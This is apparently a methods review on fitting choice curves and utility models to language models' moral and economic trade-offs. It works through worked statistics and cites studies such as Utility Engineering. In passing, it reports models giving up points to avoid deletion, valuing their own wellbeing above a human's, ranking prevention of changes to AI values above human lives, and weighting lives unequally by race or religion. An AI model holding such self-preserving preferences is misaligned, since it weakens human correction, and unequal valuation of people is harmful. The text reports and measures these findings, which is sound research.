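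If the dip persists in new runs, the researcher can write "sixteen" instead of "16", or test 15 and 17, to see whether one particular number causes it. If only that number is unusual, the researcher can report the range in which the other answers switch. If the dip appears at all the neighbouring stakes too, it is better to report all three 50 percent crossings than to choose one as the indifference rate.

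### Curves that never cross

The assistant may also keep the confidence in every run, even at N = 64. Its rate of exchange may be above 64 people, or it may give confidentiality priority over any number of nights in hospital, in which case no indifference rate exists.

With no "reveal" answers in 50 runs at N = 64, the probability of "reveal" there is below 5.8 percent at 95 percent confidence. Turning this into a lower limit on the 50 percent point requires a slope, which can't be estimated from identical answers. If b is 1.5, the 50 percent point is at least 232 people. If b is 0.5, it is at least about 3,000. A lower limit calculated with a slope from another dilemma therefore depends largely on that slope.

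A few stray answers can be more misleading than none. If the assistant reveals in 1, 0, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 1 of the 50 runs at the seven levels, a logistic fit gives a slope of about 0.13 and a 50 percent point of tens of billions of people, more than the world's population. The slope's margin of error easily includes zero, so Fieller's method gives no finite interval for the 50 percent point. The data are just as compatible with an assistant that gives confidentiality strict priority but occasionally slips.

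To investigate a possible priority, researchers can raise the stakes much further, for example to 1,000 or 100,000 people, and then make the harm more serious. If the assistant starts to reveal the secret, it is weighing the two values against each other. A control in which revealing the secret has no downside can show whether the assistant takes account of the patients at all. Very large numbers can introduce problems, because a story in which revealing one secret keeps 100,000 people out of hospital may seem implausible or suspicious.

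Himmelreich found similarly uniform answers in a version of the trolley problem where saving the larger group means pushing someone off a footbridge. GPT-4o never answered "yes" to pushing under any of the four wordings, although two of the same wording changes had raised its "yes" answers in the lever version from 14 percent to 99 or 100 percent. Its refusal to push is therefore less likely to come from the phrasing. But Himmelreich didn't vary the number of people saved, so the result could reflect either a strict rule or a very high rate of exchange. Even with a wider range of stakes, uniform answers would show only that the assistant gave one value priority at every level tested.

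## What the slope says about decisiveness

A slope of 1.48 per doubling is easier to picture as the range of stakes over which the model goes from choosing "reveal" 25 percent of the time to 75 percent. In the running example, N goes from 4.8 to 13.4 people over that range, a ratio of about 2.8. A ratio close to 1 means that the answers switch abruptly, and a large ratio means that they stay mixed over a wide range of stakes. Temperature, lapses and differences between wordings also flatten the curve, so mixed answers don't always mean that the model is undecided.

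### The 75/25 ratio

The odds of "reveal" are 3 to 1 at 75 percent and 1 to 3 at 25 percent, so the log-odds differ by 2 log 3, or 2.197. Covering that difference takes 2.197/b doublings, which gives

N₇₅ / N₂₅ = 2^(2.197/b)

A slope of 0.5 corresponds to a ratio of 21, a slope of 1 to 4.6, and a slope of 3 to 1.7. In the running example, the 95 percent interval for the slope, 1.18 to 1.77, corresponds to ratios between 2.4 and 3.6. The same error in the slope b changes the ratio much more when the curve is shallow, because b is in the denominator of an exponent.

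The ratio also makes logistic and probit fits comparable. For a probit curve it is 2^(1.349s), which gives 3.2 for the same counts. The slope of a one-token answer is proportional to 1/T, where T is the temperature, so the ratio at temperature T is the ratio at T = 1 raised to the power T. For the logistic fit, it would be 1.7 at T = 0.5 and 7.8 at T = 2.

A ratio makes sense only for a stake with a true zero, such as a number of people or a sum of money. For a severity rating, the difference between the ratings at 75 and 25 percent is more suitable. In the game where models could lose points to avoid deletion, GPT-4o's curve fell from 75 to 25 percent over 2.3 steps of severity, and GPT-5's over 5.9.

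### Four sources of a shallow curve

Suppose a researcher measures a slope of 0.74, half that of the running example, which gives a 75/25 ratio of 7.8. Four different situations could produce this slope. The model may respond weakly to the stake, with a logit gap that rises by only 0.74 per doubling. The gap may rise by 1.48 per doubling while the software samples at T = 2, which halves the measured slope. The researcher may have pooled wordings with different 50 percent points. Or the model may give each answer in 12.5 percent of runs regardless of N, and follow the original curve in the rest. The table shows the expected shares of "reveal" in each case.

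| N | Weak response, or T = 2 | Wordings differ (standard deviation 2 doublings) | Lapses of 12.5% at each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| 2 | 19% | 20% | 16% |
| 4 | 32% | 33% | 26% |
| 8 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 | 68% | 67% | 74% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% | 84% |
| 64 | 90% | 90% | 87% |

A weak response and a high temperature produce identical curves, and pooling different wordings produces a curve within about a percentage point of those. Lapses change the curve's shape, but with 50 runs at each level, a two-parameter fit to the resulting shares would usually still pass the deviance test.

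Temperature is the easiest to correct for, because the researcher usually knows the setting and can convert the slope. Lapses show up at higher stakes. At N = 1,024, a curve with a slope of 0.74 reaches 99 percent, while the model with lapses stays below 88 percent. Adding up the counts across wordings hides the differences between them, so the researcher needs to record each wording separately. The slope has to be corrected for all three before it measures how strongly the logits respond to the stake.

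### Pooled wordings and mixed-effects fits

Suppose every wording has a slope of 1.48, but the 50 percent points vary from wording to wording with a standard deviation of 2 doublings around eight people. About two thirds of the wordings then have 50 percent points between 2 and 32 people. At N = 16, the model answers "reveal" nearly every time for some wordings and "keep" nearly every time for others, and few wordings have a share close to the pooled 67 percent.

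A logistic curve with slope b is close to a normal curve with a spread of 1.7/b doublings. If w is the standard deviation of the 50 percent points, the two sources of spread combine as squares:

pooled slope ≈ 1.7 / √((1.7/b)² + w²)

With b = 1.48 and w = 2, the spread within a wording is 1.15 doublings and the total spread is 2.31 doublings, so the pooled slope is about 0.74. Even if the answers switched in a single step within every wording, the pooled slope would be only about 0.85.

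A mixed-effects fit estimates both sources of spread at once. It gives wording j its own shift u_j:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b(x − m − u_j)

The shifts come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation w. Since nobody observes u_j, the likelihood for each wording is an average over all the values it might take:

L_j = ∫ [Π p_ij^k_ij (1 − p_ij)^(n_ij − k_ij)] φ(u; 0, w²) du

Here i runs over the stake levels, p_ij is the probability from the formula above with u_j = u, and φ is the normal density. Software multiplies these likelihoods over the wordings and finds the m, b and w that maximize the product. In this example it should return a slope near 1.48, because it estimates b from how answers change with N within each wording. Most programs report the standard deviation of the intercept in log-odds, here 2.96, and dividing it by b gives w.

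The joint fit can also use wordings whose answers never cross one half in the experiment, because all the wordings share b. With w = 2, this happens for about one wording in seven, whose 50 percent point is below 1 person or above 64. A separate fit to such a wording may have no finite slope.

The number of wordings limits the precision of m. With ten wordings, its standard error is at least 2/√10, or 0.63 doublings, however many runs each wording gets. The 95 percent interval is then roughly 3 to 19 people, compared with 6.8 to 9.4 for the single wording in the running example. The model can also let b vary between wordings, but estimating that variation requires many more wordings. If the 50 percent points form two clusters, for example because of the order of the options, a term for order describes them better than a normal distribution.

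The pooled slope predicts how often users would see each answer when they phrase the dilemma in their own words, provided the tested wordings resemble theirs. The slope within a wording measures how sharply the answers to one prompt change with N, which is closer to what people mean by decisiveness.

### Twelve models choosing between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster measured slopes on a common scale for twelve models by asking them to choose between two investment portfolios for the coming year. For example, one portfolio had an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent, and the other had an expected return of 12 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent. Expected returns ranged from 2 to 18 percent and standard deviations from 10 to 55 percent. The prompt ended with "I choose Option", so that the next token would be A or B.

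Seven of the models had open weights. For these, Buchanan and Foster read the logits of the two labels on 680 pairs of portfolios. For five closed models, they sampled 20 answers at T = 1 for each of 400 pairs. They presented every pair in both orders to correct for order bias, then fitted

log-odds of A = κ(V_A − V_B), where V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return and σ is the standard deviation, both in percent. The parameter β measures risk aversion and sets the trade-off between return and risk. The scale κ is the slope, in log-odds per percentage point of value.

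All twelve models were risk averse, with β between 0.003 and 0.011, but κ ranged from 0.039 to 1.482. For the example above, the fitted formula predicts that Gemma 4 31B chooses the riskier portfolio 99.9 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 8B chooses it 53 percent of the time. The table gives each model's κ, followed by the change in value, in percentage points, needed to move the probability of choosing an option from 25 to 75 percent.

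| Model | κ | Value from 25% to 75% | Share for the favoured label, identical options | Shift from a worse third option, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 1.5 | over 99.9% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.044 | 2.1 | over 99.9% | 0.4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 3.5 | over 99.9% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.488 | 4.5 | 99.6% | 0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.393 | 5.6 | 96% | 1.1 |
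| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 5.8 | 99.6% | 1.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 7.1 | 99.3% | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.284 | 7.7 | over 99.9% | 1.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 8.8 | 60% | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 13.6 | 87% | 0.5 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 22.4 | 96% | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 57 | 58% | 0.2 |

The last two columns come from consistency tests. In one, both options were the same portfolio, so an unbiased model should have chosen each label half the time. Nine of the twelve models chose one label at least 95 percent of the time on average. In the other test, Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the first two. This shouldn't affect the odds between the original two, but it did in every model. Buchanan and Foster report both results as indices from 0 to 1, and the table converts the averages back into shares and approximate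 log-odds.

Both of these indices fall as the logits grow, so a model with a small κ easily scores well. Llama 3.1 8B ranks among the most consistent models on them, and Gemma 4 ranks as the least consistent. Dividing by κ converts the disturbances to percentage points of value. In these units, the third option shifts Llama's choices by about 4.2 points and Gemma's by 1.8. When the portfolios are identical, Llama's bias towards one label is worth about 8.6 points and Gemma's at least 7. Llama's answers look less biased mainly because its logits respond weakly to everything in the prompt.

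The κ values for open and closed models are also not strictly comparable. The formula for V doesn't describe any model perfectly, and its error varies from one pair of portfolios to another. In a regression on logits, these errors scatter the points around the line but don't necessarily change its slope. In a logistic fit to sampled answers, they flatten the curve, just as differences between wordings do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the poorest fit of the five closed models, with a pseudo-R² of 0.425 compared with 0.822 for GPT-4o. Its κ of 0.284 may therefore understate how sharply it chooses between any two portfolios.

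Training can change the slope without changing how the model ranks the portfolios. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned three copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same, nearly risk-neutral β, but with target scales of 1, 2 and 4, and the fitted scales were 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991. A steep curve can therefore come from a training target for the logits.

### Order and intensity

Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's order of preference is fairly stable but the strength of its preference is not. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, all twelve models favoured it every time. If a model preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C in 86 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. Both tests depend only on which option has the higher probability, so a disturbance matters only if it is large enough to reverse the original gap.

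In another check, Buchanan and Foster counted how often the seven open models chose the same position after the portfolios swapped places. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was clearly better, and the average gap in those comparisons, after correcting for order, was 6.1 logits. It happened in 14 percent of comparisons that traded return against risk and in 42 percent of those designed to be nearly tied, where the average gap was 1.8 logits.

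As in Huang's dilemmas, the bias matters most near a tie, so the 50 percent point can be unreliable even when clear preferences are stable. Buchanan and Foster found the same problem when they repeated the experiment on the open models with two other wordings. In five of the seven models, β changed by a larger factor across the three wordings than κ did. For Ministral 3 8B, κ stayed between 0.098 and 0.115, while β fell from 0.011 to 0.004. The models may reliably prefer a better portfolio to a worse one, but the rate at which they trade return for risk can depend more on the wording than the slope does.

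### A jump at the first unfair split

A model can respond sharply to one quantity and weakly to another in the same decision. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, showed this with a game about punishing unfairness. One player divides 30 points with another, either equally or with a split from 16:14 to 20:10 in the first player's favour. An observer with 10 points can then reduce the first player's earnings to zero, which requires giving up between 0 and 9 of those points.

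Liu and colleagues gave all 60 combinations of split and cost to 1,017 people and to four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) at a temperature of 1. Each model played 1,017 times, each time with a persona based on one of the participants. People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as the cost of punishing rose. The models' punishment rates jumped between 15:15 and 16:14 and stayed high from there to 20:10. The models generally responded less to cost than people did, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing was expensive.

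Averages over many people can look gradual even if each person has a sharp threshold, for the same reason that averages over many wordings can. Liu and colleagues partly allowed for this with a mixed-effects fit that estimated each participant's overall tendency to punish. Converted from standardised units, the human slopes were about 0.59 in log-odds for each point of unfairness and 0.28 for each point of cost. At those slopes, it takes 3.7 points of unfairness to move a typical person from 25 to 75 percent, so the gradual response isn't only a result of averaging lenient and strict people. But the fit uses the same slopes for everyone, so it could miss a group who respond to the first unfair point as abruptly as the models do.

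The models' curves have no well-defined slope in unfairness, because nearly all the change occurs between two neighbouring splits. The jump may reflect a steep response to each point or, as Liu and colleagues suggest, a rule against any unequal split. Dividing 300 points instead of 30 would help to distinguish these explanations. Under a rule, 151:149 would trigger punishment almost as often as 160:140, while a steep but continuous curve would rise between the two.

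The task around the decision also changed the slopes. In the main experiment, participants and models rated how positive and how intense their feelings were before deciding whether to punish. Liu and colleagues then ran the models without these ratings. The ratings made the models more likely to punish slightly unfair splits and less sensitive to cost. Asking for a rating can therefore change how a model responds to a stake, but this doesn't establish that the models have feelings. All four models were dated by late 2026, so the size of the difference between models and people may have changed.

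### Answer logits as confidence

A steep slope might also look like confidence, since a large logit gap makes one answer nearly certain. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the gap behaves like confidence in tasks with a correct answer, such as judging which of two patches had the higher contrast. A model computes the same logits every time it sees an identical image, so the researchers created many images at each level of difficulty that differed only in irrelevant details.

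If the gap reflects noisy evidence, answers with a larger gap should be correct more often among equally difficult images. As the task gets easier, the gap should also grow for correct answers but shrink for errors, because the evidence from an easy image would rarely favor the wrong answer by much. Kumaran and colleagues found both patterns in nearly every combination of four models and three visual tasks. For Qwen 2.5 7B judging contrast, the gap rose by 8.08 logits per unit of contrast on correct trials and fell by 1.11 on errors.

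The size of the gap also predicted which answers Qwen withdrew, and was a better predictor than the difficulty of the image. After each contrast judgement, Qwen was told to withdraw its answer unless it thought the answer was at least 60 percent likely to be correct. It withdrew 87.7 percent of its answers. Of those it kept, 99.95 percent were correct, compared with 92.2 percent overall.

In another task, the models judged which of two cities had more inhabitants. The population ratio, measured in doublings, took the place of the stake. Qwen was right only 61.8 percent of the time and its choice curve was shallow, but its average logit gap changed almost linearly with the log of the population ratio. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the shallow curve to variation in what the model recalls about each city. In a graded dilemma, different wordings or secrets could flatten the curve in the same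 way, even if the average logit gap follows the stake closely.

The confidence interpretation doesn't carry over directly to a dilemma, because neither "keep" nor "reveal" is the correct answer. A large gap can show that the model strongly favours one side, but it can't be the probability that its answer is right. Kumaran and colleagues also limit the interpretation. When they asked questions about blurred scenes of objects, the gap still predicted correct answers, but it no longer shrank for errors as the images got clearer. They don't conclude from this whether the gap is true confidence. Blur removes information without favouring either answer, so they had no model of what the evidence should look like.

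A version of their error test could still help to explain a shallow slope. The researcher would look at wordings that lead to "keep" at a stake where most lead to "reveal", rather than at errors. If the wordings only shift a common threshold, these exceptions should favour "keep" by a small margin. With b = 1.48 and w = 2, the average gap in favour of "keep", among wordings that favour it, falls from 2.4 logits at N = 8 to 1.3 at N = 64. If the gap remains large at N = 64, something else is probably producing those answers, such as a rule about confidentiality that some wordings trigger.

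A researcher could also let the assistant pass the decision to a person, as a counterpart to the option to withdraw an answer. If the assistant does this because the two sides are closely balanced, it should do so most often around the 50 percent point. If it does so equally often at every N, the topic itself is more likely the reason.

### Attention and incentives in people

For people, a steeper curve can mean that they paid more attention. Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, derives the S-shape from the cost of telling similar situations apart. Suppose a person has to choose between L and R, and R becomes the better choice once a quantity θ passes some threshold. The person chooses the curve p(θ), the probability of choosing R, that maximises

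∫ [u(θ)p(θ) − λ p′(θ)² / (p(θ)(1 − p(θ)))] dθ

Here u(θ) is the payoff from R minus the payoff from L, and λ sets the size of the penalty for attention. The second term becomes large when p changes sharply between neighbouring values of θ, so a vertical step would lose more through this term than it would gain in payoff.

To solve this, Zhang substitutes p = (1 + sin w)/2, where w is now an angle. The cost becomes λw′², and the best curve satisfies

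w″ = −u cos(w) / (4λ)

with w′ equal to zero at both ends. Below the threshold u is negative, so w″ is positive and w rises faster and faster. Above the threshold it slows down again. The choice curve is therefore steepest in the middle and flat at the ends, where it can stop short of 0 and 100 percent.

Under the theory, higher rewards make the curve steeper and bring its ends closer to 0 and 100 percent. Zhang simulated this by raising the reward for a correct answer from 20 to 160 units and fitting a logistic curve with lapses to the results. The fitted slope rose from 7.8 to 15.8, and the lapse rate at each end fell from 21 to 1 percent. On this account, slope and lapses are both signs of effort, although researchers usually treat them as separate. The simulation is not evidence about how people behave.

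Other theories explain the slope differently. Zhang mentions signal detection theory, in which the curve is shallow because perception is noisy, and drift-diffusion models, in which a person gathers evidence until they have enough to decide. Efficient coding concerns how people divide a limited capacity for precision among stimuli. In a related economic theory, the effort that attention requires depends on how much it reduces a person's uncertainty, which leads to a formula close to the logit.

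Several parts of these theories have no clear counterpart in a language model that answers with one token. The model does the same amount of computation whether N is 8 or 64, so it can't save effort on an unimportant case or gather evidence for longer on a close one. It also receives no payment for a good answer. N is one side of the dilemma, not a reward for careful thought, and the prompt states it exactly, so perceptual noise doesn't apply either. Weighing keeping a confidence against a night in hospital may still be hard for a person or a model.

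A reasoning model can compute more by writing a longer trace, which is closer to human effort. A researcher could check whether traces are longest near the 50 percent point, and whether telling the model that the decision is important makes the curve steeper. More computation needn't make the answers depend more on the stake alone, however. When Buchanan and Foster asked four open models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio, κ rose in all four, from 0.039 to 0.182 in Llama 3.1 8B. But Llama's order bias rose even faster than κ, so the bias went from being equivalent to 4.5 percentage points of value to 14.

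## Fitting many trade-offs with one model

A choice curve for a single dilemma gives one exchange rate, such as how many nights in hospital offset one broken confidence. Finding the rates among 20 kinds of good this way would take 190 curves, one for each pair. A researcher can instead pool all the pairwise choices, fit a value for every outcome, and calculate the rates from those values. Pooling needs far fewer runs per pair, but the rates depend on assumptions that a single curve avoids, and they can fall far outside the stakes that the researcher tested.

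### The method of *Utility Engineering*

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this approach on 23 language models. Their main experiment had 500 outcomes, each a short text such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". In each prompt, the model had to choose between two outcomes. In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, and they averaged over both orders of the two outcomes.

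With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, so collecting ten answers per pair in each order would take about 2.5 million calls. Mazeika and colleagues first fitted values to a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often. They then kept adding pairs of outcomes that had similar fitted values and few comparisons so far. This takes fewer calls but concentrates them on near ties, where a bias towards one label or position has the most influence.

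The model for the choices is Thurstone's, with a separate spread for each outcome. The value of outcome x follows a normal distribution with mean μ_x and variance σ_x², independently of the other outcomes, so the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

To get exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes that consist of N units of some good, such as N lives saved in a particular country. For each good, they fitted a curve to the means:

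U(N) = a ln N + c

They left out goods for which this curve had a mean squared error above 0.05. They calculated the exchange rate between two goods from the quantities at which their curves reach the same height.

The best-known rates, from early 2025, are for GPT-4o. They include roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. American lives ranked below Chinese lives, which ranked below Pakistani ones. In an experiment on quality-adjusted life years, GPT-4o's answers placed a higher value on the model's own wellbeing than on that of a middle-class American.

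The fitted values matched the choices of large models well. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The fitted values also predicted choices on held-out pairs, more accurately for larger models. But this accuracy measures only whether the predicted probability for each pair is on the correct side of 50 percent. Exchange rates depend on the distances between values, which can be wrong even when the fit orders every pair correctly.

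### A rate that changes with the quantity

Suppose a pooled fit gives the value of sparing N people a night in hospital as a₁ ln N + c₁, and the value of keeping M confidences as a₂ ln M + c₂. (These growth rates a₁ and a₂ are unrelated to the order bias a.) Setting the two values equal and solving for N gives

N = exp((c₂ − c₁)/a₁) × M^(a₂/a₁)

The number of people per confidence, N/M, is the same for every M only if a₁ = a₂. The table shows N for a₁ = 0.5 and c₂ − c₁ = 1.04. With these values, one confidence is equivalent to eight people.

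| Confidences, M | a₂ = 0.3 | a₂ = 0.5 | a₂ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 people | 8 people | 8 people |
| 10 | 32 people | 80 people | 201 people |
| 100 | 127 people | 800 people | 5,048 people |

With a₂ = 0.7, the rate rises from 8 people per confidence to 20 and then 50. The rate also depends on which good the calculation starts from. Starting from one person's night in hospital, the equal-value point is 0.23 of a confidence, or 4.4 people per confidence. Mazeika and colleagues combine the two directions so that the rates are reciprocal. A geometric mean, for example, would give 5.9. Readers can't tell from that number that the two curves disagree, so a report should give a₁ and a₂ and the quantity at which it states the rate.

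Extrapolation can have a much larger effect. Suppose the experiment covers 1 to 64 patients, a₁ is 0.25 and c₂ − c₁ is 2. The value of sparing 64 patients is then only 1.04 above c₁, so one confidence is worth more than sparing any number of patients in the experiment. The formula still gives a rate of 2,981 patients. The rate would be 786 if a₁ were 0.30 and 22,026 if a₁ were 0.20. Sampling error or a value curve that isn't quite logarithmic could easily shift a₁ by 0.05 in either direction.

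The limit on the mean squared error doesn't prevent this. A mean squared error of 0.05 corresponds to a typical miss of 0.22 in value, and when a₁ is 0.25, a miss of that size where the curves meet changes the rate by a factor of 2.4. A good whose value hardly depends on quantity can also meet the limit, because a nearly flat line fits it well. With a₁ = 0.02, a gap of 0.3 in value gives a rate of more than 3 million.

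An extreme exchange rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has a strong preference. If two goods have the same growth rate a, a tenfold exchange rate requires a gap of 2.3a between their curves. With σ = 1 for every outcome, the model would choose one unit of the favoured good over one unit of the other in 56 percent of runs if a = 0.1, and in 95 percent if a = 1. Publishing this percentage next to the exchange rate would let readers distinguish the two cases.

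### Later runs on newer models

A pseudonymous blogger, Arctotherium, applied a similar method to models from 2025. The forum post *frontier llm race sex exchange rates* reproduces the main results, which concern saving people from terminal illness. GPT-5 valued most racial groups almost equally but valued white people about one twentieth as much as the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued a white person one eighth as much as a Black person and one eighteenth as much as a South Asian person. Grok 4 Fast was approximately egalitarian. These figures come from one blogger, and the post gives no error bars.

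One result suggests that the values depend on how people are described rather than on who they are. Among categories related to immigration, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest and "illegal aliens" second lowest, although the two terms refer to largely the same people. It valued undocumented immigrants about 7,000 times as much as agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Unless the experiment included outcomes with thousands of agents, that ratio is an extrapolation.

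*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) asked GPT-5.1 about all 10,296 pairs of 144 classroom scenarios, five times in each order. The fitted values predicted the preferred scenario in 92.79 percent of pairs, and 99.78 percent of sampled triples had no cycles. Every teaching principle appeared in a version that followed it, a neutral one and one that contradicted it, so many pairs were probably easy to order, which makes high scores easier to reach. The scenarios had no quantities, so the study gives no exchange rates.

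Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether rates stay the same when the task around the choice changes. They had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose between the outcomes in every pair from a set of 50, ten times in each order. The models chose either in answer to a plain question or while working on a news article, Reddit post, school essay or vlog script. In all five settings, they could first reason for up to 768 tokens.

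The overall ranking hardly changed, with an average rank correlation between settings of 0.96, where 1 means identical order. But 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest ratio of fitted values across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. This factor was 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the school essay setting, Claude ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog script setting and for none in the other three settings.

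Trhlik and colleagues call the ratio μ_A/μ_B an exchange rate, but it differs from the quantity at which two curves meet. Comparisons don't determine a zero point for the values, as *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (Vojnović and Yun, 2017) also points out. Adding 1 to every value therefore changes no predicted choice, but it turns a ratio of 2 to 1 into 3 to 2. Trhlik and colleagues set the outcome "no change" to zero in every setting, which makes the ratios comparable but very unstable for outcomes with values near zero. The largest of five noisy estimates divided by the smallest would exceed 1 even if the setting had no effect, so the 2.47 partly reflects sampling error. The changes in rank are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the choice of zero.

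### What pooling gains

A direct curve is a special case of the pooled model. If one confidence has the value c₂, the patients' outcomes have the value a₁ ln N + c₁, and the noise is the same at every N, the probability of revealing is

p = Φ((a₁ ln N + c₁ − c₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

This is a probit curve in log N. Its 50 percent point is the exchange rate for one confidence, and its slope is a₁ ln 2 / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) per doubling. The direct fit estimates these two numbers only from choices between patients and the confidence, while the pooled fit also uses every other comparison that involves patients or the confidence.

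Pooling can require considerably fewer answers than fitting each curve directly. Twenty goods form 190 pairs, and fitting a curve to each pair with 50 runs at each of seven stake levels would take 66,500 answers. In a pooled design, the same 20 goods at five quantities each make 100 outcomes. If each outcome appears in 20 pairs, there are 1,000 pairs, and 20 answers per pair makes 20,000 answers.

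The saving depends on which pairs the researcher selects. Vojnović and Yun show that the estimation error depends on how well the comparisons connect the items. If nearly all the questions compare one number of patients with another, or one number of confidences with another, the researcher can estimate a₁ and a₂ precisely. But the estimate of the gap c₂ − c₁, which sets the exchange rate, then depends on the few questions that compare patients with confidences.

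Pooling also puts all the goods on one scale. Suppose one confidence is worth eight nights in hospital, one night in hospital is worth three missed appointments, and all three goods have the same growth rate. The pooled model then implies that one confidence is worth 24 missed appointments. Fitting a separate curve to each pair of goods would show whether the language model's choices agree with that value, which the pooled fit imposes.

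*Utility Engineering* itself fits curves directly for one question, how models discount delayed money. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a logistic curve and read off the later amount that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. They had little need to fit a value for every sum because the question involved only one type of trade-off and a well-defined stake.

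### One value for each outcome

The pooled model assumes that an outcome has the same average value in every pair. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested a related assumption on seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks, such as judging which of two cities has more inhabitants, which joke is funnier, or which person a runaway car should sacrifice.

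If each item has one value and the noise has the same distribution for all items, the choice shares must satisfy a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. When a model chooses i over j and j over k, each at least half the time, it must choose i over k at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Chawla and colleagues found that the models they tested violated this condition more than such noise could explain. The violations were significant for every model and task, even with the wording and item order fixed.

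The model in *Utility Engineering* may still fit this result, because it allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose i, j and k have average values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and that σ is 2 for i and 0.1 for the other two. The formula gives 60 percent for i over j, almost 100 percent for j over k, and only 69 percent for i over k. But unequal noise can't produce a cycle in which i usually beats j, j usually beats k, and k usually beats i, because the outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time. GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. If a cycle like this persists in further runs, no single set of values can reproduce it.

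Cycles may be rarer in *Utility Engineering* than in car dilemmas because its outcomes differ much more in value than the people in a car dilemma do. They range from kayaks to asteroid strikes, so most triples have an obvious order.

Chawla and colleagues explain the violations with a mixture in which each answer follows one of several orderings, chosen at random. Each ordering has its own values and its own share of random answers. The mixture often predicted held-out choices better than a single ordering did. In the car dilemmas, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, though the method was less reliable with five orderings than with four or fewer.

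A model with several orderings doesn't necessarily have several systems of values. OLMo 3 7B had 4.9 orderings for city populations, even though each question has a correct answer. But a pooled fit to a mixture of orderings gives a single rate, which may match none of them.

### Noise on a common scale

Even with a separate σ for each outcome, the pooled model assumes that the noise on different outcomes is independent. In the running example, a probit fit gives a slope of 0.81 per doubling for patients against a confidence. If the noise comes equally from both sides, the pooled model predicts that the assistant prefers sparing 16 people to sparing eight in Φ(0.81), or 79 percent, of runs. A capable language model would probably choose 16 nearly every time, because any uncertainty about the harm of a night in hospital affects both options equally.

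A fit that assigns all the noise to the confidence would predict many mistakes in choices between one confidence and two. Any other fit has to make the value curve for patients steeper than the one that governs choices between patients and confidences. This may hardly affect the rate if the answers switch inside the tested range, but it puts an extrapolated rate too close to the tested stakes.

In 2011 the economist Nathaniel Wilcox raised a similar problem for choices between gambles. The usual models multiply the difference in expected utility by one precision parameter in every context, where a context is the set of possible payoffs. This can produce the reversal in Apesteguia and Ballester's example, where the predicted share for the gamble rises again at high risk aversion. Wilcox proposed dividing the difference by the range of utilities in the context:

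p = F(λ(V_S − V_R) / (u_max − u_min))

Here V_S and V_R are the values of the safer and riskier gamble, u_max and u_min are the utilities of the best and worst payoffs, λ is the precision, and F is a function such as the logistic curve. With a logistic F and λ = 4, a chooser facing a utility difference of 1 picks the better option 88 percent of the time when the utility range is 2, and 55 percent of the time when it is 20. Fitting the usual model to each context separately would give a precision ten times as high in the context with the smaller range, although λ is the same in both.

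This problem arises whenever a pooled fit to language model choices combines small stakes with catastrophes. A difference of one unit between two small gifts may produce more consistent choices than the same difference between two disasters. Helzner makes the related point that precision can be estimated from choices only as a product with differences in value, so a precision estimate depends on how far apart the options are. He therefore draws conclusions about precision only from comparisons within one experimental design.

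### A hierarchical fit

A hierarchical logistic fit is a compromise between separate curves and one pooled model. It gives each dilemma d its own curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b_d(x − m_d)

The 50 percent points m_d come from a normal distribution with mean M and standard deviation w, and the slopes b_d come from a distribution over positive values. The software estimates these distributions together with the individual curves. This extends the mixed-effects fit from different wordings to different secrets and harms, each with its own slope.

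Dilemmas with little data borrow from the others. If a dilemma's own data give an estimate m̂_d with standard error s_d, the combined estimate is approximately

(w² m̂_d + s_d² M) / (w² + s_d²)

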